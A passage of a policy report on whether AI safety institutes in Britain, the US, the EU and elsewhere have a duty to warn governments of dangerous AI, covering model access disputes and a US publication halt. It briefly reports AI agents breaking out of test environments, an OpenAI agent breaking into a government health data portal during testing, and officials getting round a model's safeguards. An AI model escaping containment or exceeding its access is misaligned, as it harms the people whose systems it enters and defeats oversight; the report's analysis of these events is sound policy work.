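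The committee struggled partly because it could only recommend declaring an emergency or not declaring one. At the January meeting it asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. In June 2024 member states amended the regulations, with effect from September 2025 for the countries that accepted the changes, but they added a level above the existing one, called a "pandemic emergency". The new level may help prompt governments to act if they ignored the first declaration. A committee with incomplete evidence still has no formal way to issue a lower-level alert.

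### What the four have in common

| | US intelligence warning | European Systemic Risk Board | US National Weather Service | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Directives of the Director of Central Intelligence | Regulation 1092/2010 | Act of 1890 and later laws | International Health Regulations |
| Trigger | Judgement that serious harm may come, within six months under the 1992 rules | Significant systemic risk, as the Board judges it | Mostly fixed physical criteria | Four questions for governments, then the Director-General's decision |
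| Product | Warning report, sometimes a fuller estimate | Warning or recommendation | Watch, advisory, warning | Emergency declaration; pandemic emergency since 2025 |
| Cadence | Weekly report under the Watch Committee; as needed from 1992 | As needed; at least four meetings a year | Continuous | As needed; recommendations lapse after three months |
| Addressee | Heads of agencies, then policymakers | EU, member states, financial authorities | The public and emergency managers | Governments |
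| Duty to respond | Agencies must reply in writing; policymakers need not | "Act or explain", for recommendations only | None for the public | Governments must justify strict travel or trade measures |
| Test case | Kuwait, 1990: eight days' warning, little action | General warning, 2022: public a week after adoption | Joplin, 2011: 17 minutes' warning, many did not shelter | COVID-19, 2020: declaration a week late, then slow action |

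In all four systems, a written document assigns the task of warning. Each system keeps its warnings distinct from routine reports, so that a minister or a householder can recognise them, and each has an identifiable person or group that decides when to issue one. That decision is easiest where the criteria are set in advance, as they are at the tsunami centres, and slowest where a committee must agree on what a word such as "significant" or "extraordinary" means.

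Graded alerts let an office warn before it is sure, but the number of grades is a compromise. Proctor points out that an office that warns only when a threat crosses a set threshold may be silent for so long that people think nobody is watching. If it reports every small change, they stop listening. The weather service's grades work fairly well because each one is tied to a particular action, which helps the recipient more than a finer scale of danger would.

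AI resembles some of these hazards much more than others. Tsunami forecasters can rely on physics. In the open ocean a tsunami travels at about √(g × d), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and d is the depth of the water. In water 4,000 metres deep, that is a little over 700 kilometres an hour, so a coast 3,000 kilometres away has about four hours. No comparable law predicts from an AI model's size or test score when somebody will do serious harm with it. Forecasters can extrapolate trends in capability, but those trends may speed up or stop, and harm also depends on what people choose to do.

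Generals, investors and AI developers also react to warnings, which a tsunami does not, and a financial warning can start the run it was meant to prevent. AI has one advantage over earthquakes, because the few companies that build the most capable models could delay a release.

Warning offices also differ in how often the events they warn about normally happen (the base rate). The United States has more than a thousand tornadoes in a typical year, so a forecaster can learn from mistakes within a season. WHO declared only eight international emergencies between 2009 and the end of 2024. Intelligence officers have had a fair number of crises to study, but in *Warning and Crisis Management* a National Intelligence Officer for Warning writes that those he had worked on "were all different".

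Even a perfect record is limited evidence when there have been few events. An office that warned of eight events out of eight could still have a true detection rate as low as 69%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it warned of the only event so far, the true rate could be as low as 5%. Frontier AI has not yet caused catastrophic harm, so nobody can yet calculate a detection rate or a false alarm ratio for a body that warns of it. Such a body would have to earn trust in other ways, for instance by warning of smaller AI incidents that happen often enough to score its warnings.

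## Whether any AI institute has a duty to warn

No law requires the British or the American institute to warn anyone of a dangerous development in AI. The closest thing in law to a formal AI warning comes from a panel of experts in the European Union, which can choose whether to send one.

An institute's staff may have permission to warn without having a mandate, power or duty to do so. For example, an analyst might find that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If she has permission to warn, nobody may punish her for telling a minister, but she is obliged to tell him only if she has a duty to warn.

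The US Whistleblower Protection Act protects most federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but it does not require them to disclose it. Whether an institute's founding text permits or requires it to warn often depends on whether the drafters wrote "may" or "shall".

### The British institute

UK AISI has no statute, but it has something close to a mandate to warn. The policy paper that launched it, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Ministers also expected progress in evaluations to "act as an early warning system for some of the most concerning risks".

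The rest of the paper is more cautious. The institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and is not responsible for decisions to release a model. It is to share its findings "appropriately" with policymakers, regulators, companies, foreign partners and the public, which leaves it to decide whom to tell and when. The paper does not require it to disclose any particular finding. The government hoped that companies would act on the institute's results where governments identified risks, but it set no similar expectation for ministers.

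The mission has since changed to equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks, according to the AI Security Institute's *About us* page. The new wording names governments as the audience, which is an improvement on "humanity", but it no longer implies that the information must arrive in time. If the institute published an excellent study of a dangerous capability six months after criminals had used it, it would have failed in its earlier aim of minimising surprise but could still claim to have improved scientific understanding.

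Ministers have not presented this as a change of purpose. When the institute was renamed in February 2025, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee the same day, Kyle described the institute's task as building evidence to help policymakers keep the country safe. He also promised to keep both Houses of Parliament informed about its work, but his promise placed no obligation on the institute.

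In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions. In reply, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described the institute's research and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, but did not answer yes or no. A body can have a duty to warn without regulatory functions, however. The US National Weather Service, for example, issues tornado warnings but has no authority to make anyone take shelter.

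In September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, the AI minister gave Parliament another account of the institute. He wrote in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that it exists to understand the most advanced systems, work with developers before release and ground policy in independent evidence. He reported the institute's finding, published in May, that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, with the newest models well above that trend. He added his own judgement that if capabilities advanced faster than the means of controlling them, the result could be a significant risk to public safety and national security. The institute currently supplies the evidence, and a minister decides whether and when to issue a warning based on it.

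The government has since promised more, but only in general terms. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes the same minister as saying in October, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes planned amendments to a cyber security bill, which concern how organisations would report serious incidents and near misses to the government. The amendments would not settle what the institute must tell ministers.

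The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the British framework, including missing risk thresholds, no legal right of access to models and no power to halt a deployment. It does not list the lack of a duty on the institute to warn ministers. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute, with the institute continuing to provide technical evidence. Filling two of the gaps would still help a warning body, because it could use risk thresholds to decide when to warn and a right of access to models to find more to warn about.

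The only bill aimed squarely at the largest dangers comes from Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher. It would ban artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could seriously damage national security by rendering human authorities ineffective. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the bill would also set up a framework to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could be used to build such a system. An office that monitored precursors would be well placed to warn. But the bill has no government backing and, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, due on 13 November.

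### The American centre

The US centre has changed its name often and has little legal protection. Congress funds it but has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out. An administration can therefore change the centre's task without a vote in Congress. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing that the centre should focus on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. If the centre followed his advice closely, it would have little time to issue warnings.

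The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had given the centre a wider role, recommending that it lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers, and study foreign models for hidden weaknesses. The plan also recommended that NIST add AI to existing plans for handling cyber incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the guidance that NIST later published in response. These recommendations give the centre a mandate to evaluate, and arguably a reason to report what it finds, but they do not specify a result that would require it to alert the President.

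In practice, the centre's reporting line to the White House is informal. Two former officials told reporters that its staff had recently been asked to report to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Supporters think the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Both could be right. A warning would reach the White House more directly, but if somebody blocked it on the way, there might be no record of it.

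Congress has a bill that would put the centre on a firmer footing. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363 with four co-sponsors on 18 June 2026, as the official record of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) shows. The bill would rename the centre once more, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The June text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) contains four provisions that bear on warning:

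| Task | Operative word | Who acts, and for whom | Nature of the provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate frontier systems and assess trends in AI | "shall" | The centre's director | Mandate to study |
| Submit assessments and recommendations | "may" | The director, to the National Security Council and the White House science office | Power to warn |
| Publish evaluations | "may" | The director, to the public | Permission |
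| Report on "new or emerging capabilities" | "shall" | The Secretary of Commerce, to two committees of Congress each year | Duty to report |

The second provision would be a real advance because the director could take a finding straight to the President's main security advisers without first persuading the head of NIST and the Secretary of Commerce. But it would not require the director to report anything.

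The bill's only requirement to tell anyone about dangerous capabilities is the yearly report. It covers capabilities that could affect national or economic security, both those that AI systems already have and those that the director expects them "to plausibly" have in the coming years. That is a better standard for warning than the centre's present focus on "demonstrable risks", but the report's timing is much less suited to warning. The report is due within 90 days of the President's budget, which by law should reach Congress by the first Monday in February, so it should normally arrive by early May. If the centre discovered a capability in the middle of May, the Secretary would not have to report it for almost a year, and by then an open-weight model might well have it too.

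The bill would also prohibit anyone from publishing what companies tell the centre without their consent, and prohibit federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate the company's related activities. Officials who received a warning based on that information could still repair government networks or alert hospitals, but they would find it harder to order the company to delay its model. An employee who published the information would probably lose whistleblower protection, since the law generally excludes disclosures that a statute forbids, but could still take it to an inspector general.

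The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. Obernolte offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise the centre's funding from $20 million to $100 million a year and another to lift its cap of 15 technical experts, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee accepted an amendment that would have the centre assess trends in autonomous AI research, in which AI does the work of AI researchers. These trends are important because AI that speeds up its own development could shorten the lead time for every other warning. The committee's summary of the amendment does not mention a duty to alert anyone if the trend accelerates.

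The full House had not voted on the bill by mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow" and reports that he hoped to combine several AI bills for a vote in December. In late November he still hoped the House would pass the legislation before the new Congress opened on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The version described there would give the centre $100 million a year. If the bill does not become law before then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both houses.

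Other American proposals would put obligations on developers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the FRONTIER Act would make them report safety incidents, and a revision that a Democratic co-author is working on would add disclosure and audits where AI systems help build their successors. An executive order of 2 June 2026 instead directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners.

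A bill introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would replace that choice with an obligation. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber-attacks or help with biological and other weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This is stronger than a duty to warn in that the company has to respond. But the review covers one model at a time, and it would bypass the centre that Obernolte's bill is meant to strengthen.

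### The EU's qualified alert

The EU AI Office has legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. Under the AI Act it can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. The European Commission, which the Office is part of, can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

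Article 90 of the Act adds a form of warning called a qualified alert, which a scientific panel of independent experts may send to the AI Office. The panel may send one if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, which bring stricter obligations for its developer. The Act presumes that a model meets these conditions if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> basic arithmetical operations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less computation that are as capable.

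An alert must describe the facts, explain why the panel is concerned and name a contact at the company. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, must then inform a board of representatives of the member states before it uses its powers to look into the matter. But it "may" use those powers, just as the panel "may" send the alert. Another article lists alerting the Office among the panel's tasks, so the panel has a mandate and a power to warn, but no duty to do so. The Commission has no deadline for deciding what to do or explaining why it has done nothing.

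Among the texts considered here, this is the nearest thing in law to an AI warning power. It has an author, an addressee, stated grounds and a form clearly distinct from a research paper. Its standard of proof, "reason to suspect", is sensibly low.

The words "concrete identifiable risk" are less helpful, because they tie an alert to a particular model. Suppose the panel concluded that AI research was accelerating across the whole industry and that governments had a year to prepare. No single model would pose that risk, so the panel would have trouble justifying an alert under Article 90. It could still advise the AI Office in other ways, but that advice would not have the formal status of an alert. The panel also has limited access to evidence, because it cannot demand documents from a company directly and has to ask the Commission, which may refuse.

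The article has applied only since 2 August 2026, after that summer's best-known incidents had begun. It does not require anyone to publish an alert, so the panel could send one without the public knowing. A qualified alert is more like the European Systemic Risk Board's warnings than its stronger recommendations, because nobody has to reply to it.

### Korea and other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute and gives it tasks such as analysing risks, researching methods of evaluation and cooperating with other countries. The institute therefore has a firmer legal basis than the British one, since a later minister cannot change those tasks alone. But the tasks are mostly research, and the Act does not oblige the institute to issue warnings. The Act's safety obligations for very large AI systems fall on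 the companies that develop and run them.

Japan's 2025 AI law tells the national government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to offer guidance and information based on what it learns. This duty falls on the government as a whole, not on the Japanese institute. Canada created its institute without a statute, and its proposed AI law lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Singapore, Australia and India also set up their institutes by government decision. None of these institutes, nor their Chinese counterpart, has a known legal duty to warn of dangerous frontier models.

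### Does an aim of preventing surprise imply a duty?

Since no statute obliges UK AISI to warn, anyone who thinks it must do so has to argue from its purpose. The argument runs as follows:

1. The government set up the institute to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI.
2. A danger known only inside the institute will still surprise everyone else.
3. If the institute finds such a danger and tells nobody who can act, it therefore fails at its purpose.
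4. A public body ought to do what its purpose requires, unless the cost is too high.
5. The institute therefore ought to warn when it finds a danger of this kind.

One objection to the first premise is that the mission has changed. The argument mostly survives, because an institute cannot equip a government with an understanding that it withholds. But it no longer supports a duty to warn quickly, since a government can gain understanding from a yearly report but may need a warning the same week.

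Critics could also question the second premise, because routine publication of test results reduces surprise too, and a minister with good advisers might see the danger in a graph. This is true of easy cases, but in harder ones somebody has to interpret the results, and the institute's staff are probably best placed to do so.

The larger gap is between what the institute ought to do and what it is legally required to do. The 2023 paper is a policy statement that sets no conditions under which silence would be a breach, and no penalty for it. The argument therefore supports a professional responsibility to warn, which a minister could reasonably expect the institute's directors to honour, but it does not establish a legal duty.

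Ordinary rules for officials fill part of this gap. The British Civil Service Code, which has a statutory basis, requires civil servants to give ministers advice based on the evidence and forbids them to "ignore inconvenient facts or relevant considerations" or knowingly mislead. If a minister asks the institute's officials whether a new model is dangerous, they cannot leave out a worrying test result because it would annoy the model's developer. The code is much less definite about what officials must report unasked, and it sets no threshold or deadline for an AI finding. Its duties apply inside government, so an official can meet them without the public learning of the danger.

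### What a duty might cost

The main objection to a legal duty is that it could reduce the information an institute has to base warnings on. Companies that now show their models voluntarily may show fewer, or show them later, if they expect every worrying result to lead to a warning. Staff may also stop writing valuable early memos, such as one saying "this looks bad, but we have only run it twice", if each memo could count as a formal warning.

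The trade-off can be put in simple terms. Suppose that an institute without a duty reports a share *w* of the dangers it finds. With a duty it reports all of them, but loses some access and finds only a share *r* of what it found before. The duty then increases the number of dangers reported if

r > w

If a duty to warn makes an institute report every danger it finds, but leaves it with only 70% of its access, it will report about seven dangers in ten. That is an improvement if it would otherwise have reported five, but a loss if it would have reported nine. This calculation leaves out the harm from false alarms, which a duty might increase because officials who expect blame for silence have a reason to warn about everything.

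Neither number is known. UK AISI's directors wrote publicly to the prime minister in November 2026 although no law required them to, which suggests that *w* is well above zero there. The American centre stopped publishing its safety reports, which is less encouraging, though its staff may have briefed officials privately. As for *r*, companies and governments can withdraw access for reasons unrelated to warnings. Before British testing resumed in October, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing the newest American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

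The objection is strongest against a duty to warn in public. Companies that show their models to a government institute must already expect it to tell its own government what it finds, so a duty to warn that government confidentially should reduce access much less. A legal right to see models would reduce the problem further, although Britain would struggle to enforce one against American and Chinese developers. Even then, a company could hand over everything the law required and stop answering informal questions.

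A workable duty could therefore be narrow. The head of an institute would have to warn a named minister after finding reason to suspect that a model gave many people a means of mass harm. The warning would have to be private, arrive within a few days and include an estimate of how likely the harm was. The minister would have to reply in writing by a fixed date, as American intelligence agencies had to reply to warning reports under 1992 rules. The duty would not cover rough early memos until the head judged that they met the standard.

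## What the institutes may see and what they may say

Even a well-drafted duty to warn would achieve little if an institute cannot examine a dangerous model or needs permission to talk about it. Both problems arose in 2026. The British institute did not get to test at least one of the year's leading models before release, and the American centre stopped publishing its assessments of particular models.

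### How voluntary access works

Neither institute can compel a company to give it access to a model before release, so both rely on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024, and the Trump administration kept the practice when it renamed the American institute the next year, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Testers usually work with the model remotely, so the company keeps the model and can end access at any time.

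Some companies also let testers use a model with its safeguards switched off. Suppose a model helps with 60% of dangerous requests without safeguards and 2% with them. Testers who saw only the finished product would record 2%, and would not learn how much a criminal could gain by bypassing the safeguards. Developers sometimes share internal information too. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had told British and American testers how its safeguards worked and what their known weaknesses were.

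The agreements mainly cover the release of models and leave out much of what happens before it. A company's own staff may use a new model for weeks or months before anyone outside sees it (internal deployment), and a model still in training can do damage if it has access to the internet. In September 2026 Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that the break-in happened during testing. A government test shortly before release would come too late to prevent such an incident.

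Peter Wallich, a former adviser at UK AISI, points out in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that some problems appear only once companies and public agencies are using a model, so evaluation tends to lag behind deployment.

The blind spot before release includes one of the dangers de Zoete and Burnikell raised in their November letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They wrote that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that AI improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". This work goes on inside the companies, before there is a finished model to hand over. That weekend Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and asked what they were seeing in their own research. Such a call is a poor substitute for regular access, because a prime minister can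 only ask about what he already suspects, and the companies choose how to answer.

### The British access dispute

In the first half of 2026, Britain had better access to AI models than most other governments. In April, while UK AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos, Politico spoke to officials at eight European cyber security agencies. Only the German agency confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

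That same month the US government temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, after officials found a way round the safeguards. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology, MLex reported. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language account of the dispute, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

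Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. UK AISI was not among them, the first time Anthropic had left it out of testing before a release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A British government source told the Financial Times that some officials suspected Washington had asked for the exclusion, but had no confirmation. Anthropic declined to comment. A week earlier, the company had said it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

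Henry de Zoete, one of UK AISI's directors, confirmed the gap in a letter to a Commons committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. In the institute's defence, he said it still tested "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The defence is reasonable up to a point. If several companies reach a similar level at about the same time, testing one model gives a fair idea of what the others can do. It shows much less about how another company's safeguards fail or how its agents behave unsupervised. The defence also depends on at least one leading company continuing to cooperate, which was in doubt within weeks.

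On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. According to CNA, Politico's sources were two unnamed people, a senior US administration official and another person familiar with the matter. Mint reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber security office. The senior official told Politico that a review in Washington first was "our policy with every new frontier model". An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that a second Anthropic model had been withheld within a month, but ministers have not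 confirmed this.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on 12 October that the institute was evaluating the latest models, but this did not clearly end the dispute. He did not say that testing had resumed, and The Indian Express notes that ministers had never admitted to a wider loss of access. The only model he named was Gemini 4 Argon, made by Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. When reporters asked about access, Narayan said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the newest models, but added that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be clear-eyed about how permanent any arrangement was.

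| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release | The institute's director, in a letter to MPs | Confirmed |
| Anthropic withheld it at Washington's request | Suspicion among some British officials | Unconfirmed |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models pending a US review | Unnamed American and British officials | Reported by several outlets, not confirmed on the record |
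| UK AISI lost access to further models in September | Press reports | Unconfirmed by ministers |
| UK AISI was testing the latest models in October | The AI minister | Confirmed for Gemini 4 Argon, unclear for OpenAI and Anthropic |

A short American review may not hinder British testers much. But if Washington used the full 30 days that the June executive order envisages, and UK AISI needed two weeks after that, the company would have to hold its model back for more than six weeks or release it before UK AISI had finished. A company with competitors close behind would probably release it early.

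### The American publication halt

The American centre could still see new models but had growing trouble telling the public about them. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the centre new models for security tests before release. By 11 May the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. Officials did not explain why to Reuters, whose report CNA published as *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

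In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report, explained that White House officials had told the centre to take the announcement down while they finished the executive order. After President Trump signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented it. The centre could still test models and work with other agencies.

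The Journal relied on unnamed sources for all of this. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying only that the whole administration was working closely together. There is stronger evidence that the reports stopped, because members of Congress later asked about it.

Officials may have had a security reason for the halt, since foreign governments and criminals can learn from a public assessment what a powerful model is good at. The Journal's sources also described a struggle for control. Some officials thought the order had set up a new group to do work the centre was already doing, and saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. A national security memo issued the same week mentioned security officials, but not the centre, in its section on AI threats.

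During these months the centre had no settled leader to argue for publication. The director who lost the job in April, within days of starting, was a former Anthropic researcher, and some officials linked his removal to the administration's feud with that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment was temporary from the start, and that the department expected to name a replacement within weeks. The department had not done so by November.

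By the time Congress began asking about the reports in August, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give more money and support to the centre, which examines the company's models. OpenAI had reason to fear being reviewed by national security officials instead. Analysts told the Journal that those officials might judge a model too risky and slow its release.

The rules for the new arrangement are hard to find. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that around the start of November Cairncross's office declined to release key documents on the government's voluntary testing framework, although it had reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The centre's informal reporting line to the White House is also unclear, because the Associated Press account of 8 November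 did not identify the office involved.

The June instruction was supposed to last only while officials carried out the order, but five months later the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. This was too broad, since the centre continued to issue guidance on how to run tests and handle incidents. But it stopped publishing its judgements on how safely particular systems performed, which were the closest thing it had to public warnings.

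### What silence means

Limits on access and limits on speech make each other worse. Suppose that 10% of new models are seriously dangerous (*p* = 0.1). An institute tests a share *a* of all new models and is free to publish a share *s* of the dangers it finds. If it publishes nothing about a new model, the chance that the model is dangerous is

p(1 − as) / (1 − pas)

If the institute tests everything and publishes every danger, *a* and *s* are both 1, and its silence reduces the chance to zero. If both are 90%, the chance is about 2%. If both are 50%, it is 7.7%, only slightly below the 10% people would assume without the institute.

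The formula assumes that the tests catch every danger and that companies are as willing to show dangerous models as safe ones. The second assumption may well be false. The one model UK AISI did not see was Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic presented as its most advanced for biology and cyber security.

The British government makes UK AISI's silence even harder to interpret. In January 2026 an MP asked which companies had shown the institute their latest models before release. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on this, for commercial and security reasons. When the institute publishes nothing about a new model, outsiders can't tell whether it found no danger, found one and reported it privately, or never saw the model. Publishing a list of tested models, without results, would remove some of this doubt at little risk.

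### Private and public warning

Supporters of private warning can argue first that some findings, such as that a model can break into a common type of network, will interest criminals as much as defenders. A private warning also gives the government time to repair its own systems. But this argument mainly supports keeping the methods secret. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models and gave its results in aggregate, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) explains. Readers could learn how fast capabilities were rising without learning how to attack anything. But aggregate results do not tell a hospital which model to worry about.

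Secrecy may also keep companies cooperative, since a duty to warn in public might drive them away. OpenAI defended the American centre after years of dealing with a body that published findings, which counts somewhat against this. But the evidence is weak, because several of the centre's best-known assessments were of Chinese rivals, and OpenAI had little reason to mind those.

Institutes can also warn ministers in private, where officials can be blunter. A minister who hears early has time to choose a response before reporters demand one, but also time to bury the warning. Private discussion can also exclude useful people. Wallich told GovInsider that long security clearance procedures can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for many years from sharing what they know in classified settings. A secret warning may therefore reach the minister after fewer people have checked it.

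The best argument for public warning is that ministers often cannot take the precaution themselves, because they do not run the computers of banks, shops and factories. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the UK government told business leaders in an open letter that UK AISI had found the model substantially better at cyber-attacks than any it had assessed before. A confidential note to the Cabinet could not have reached those firms, which can respond to a warning by installing security updates sooner. Public warnings work less well when readers have nothing in particular to do, as when a householder reads that AI may escape human control.

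Publication also lets Parliament and voters check who knew what, and when. Without it, they depend on the institute's willingness to talk to them, which can be limited. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that his committee of MPs had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for an answer. The institute then offered a date when members would be away. But publication could discourage frank early memos, as a legal duty might.

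A published warning is also hard to suppress. The Commerce Department deleted its May announcement, but journalists had already read it, and the deletion became news. Officials who understand this will intervene before publication, as they reportedly did in June when they stopped the reports. Publishing protects a warning only if the institute can publish without asking the people the warning might embarrass.

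A sensible compromise is to warn privately first and publish the main conclusion after a fixed delay, leaving out dangerous details. Security researchers often give a software maker around 90 days to repair a flaw before describing it publicly. The European Systemic Risk Board likewise votes separately on whether to publish a warning. For AI, the delay would usually have to be shorter than 90 days, since open-weight models may be only four to seven months behind the leading models.

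The letter that UK AISI's directors sent to Burnham on 29 November came close to this pattern. He asked the institute to publish it the next day, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). He read its main conclusion aloud to a committee of MPs that day. The directors wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

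The letter shows that a frank warning can pass quickly from an institute to a head of government and on to the public. It is weaker evidence that the institute is free to speak, because the message suited a prime minister who was about to propose an international agreement on AI. The one-day gap also suggests that the directors may have expected publication when they wrote it. If the letter had criticised the government's own use of AI, Burnham could have kept it private, and no known rule would have let the directors publish it over his objection.

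### Closeness to the head of government

Britain's experience gives some support to the hope that the American centre's link to the White House will bring it prominence and money. Three months after UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the government promised it another £120 million, though the government might have done so anyway because of the summer's incidents with AI agents.

La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* carries the Associated Press story in full. In it, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, argues that treating model safety as a national security matter gives officials grounds for secrecy and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background. His argument adds to the critics' fear that officials will mute the centre's findings. Events so far support the critics. By the time of the story, White House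 officials had reportedly removed a director, an announcement and a series of reports, while the centre's budget remained at $10 million. Closeness could still help if the White House replaced the informal arrangement with a written one that named an official to receive findings and set a rule on when the centre may publish.

UK AISI's move in July 2026 created no right to see models, but it put the institute closer to a prime minister who can raise access with an American president. That is valuable when the obstacle is another government rather than a company. Burnham met Trump in New York on 22 September, during a trip on which he promoted the institute as a leader in AI safety. Politico reported the White House request two days later, so his support had not prevented it. Narayan, however, credited talks with the Americans for his confidence in October. The risk is that access gets traded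 against tariffs or defence in a wider negotiation, and that foreign developers come to see the testers as an arm of the prime minister's office.

The move to the Cabinet Office brought UK AISI closer to the prime minister, the person most able to act on its warnings, though it already had a direct link. According to the institute, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser earlier in 2026. But the Cabinet Office has other tasks that may conflict with giving warnings. It now leads the adoption of AI across the Civil Service, and a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is meant to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth. If UK AISI found a serious fault in a model that thousands of civil servants had just begun to use, its directors would have to report it to the department responsible for the rollout.

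## Capability evaluations as a source of warning

UK AISI's directors can write directly to the prime minister, but their staff mostly produce test results. A score means little to a minister until someone works out what the model could do outside the test, and how soon. UK AISI publishes much of this analysis, but it usually does not say how likely serious harm is or when the government should act.

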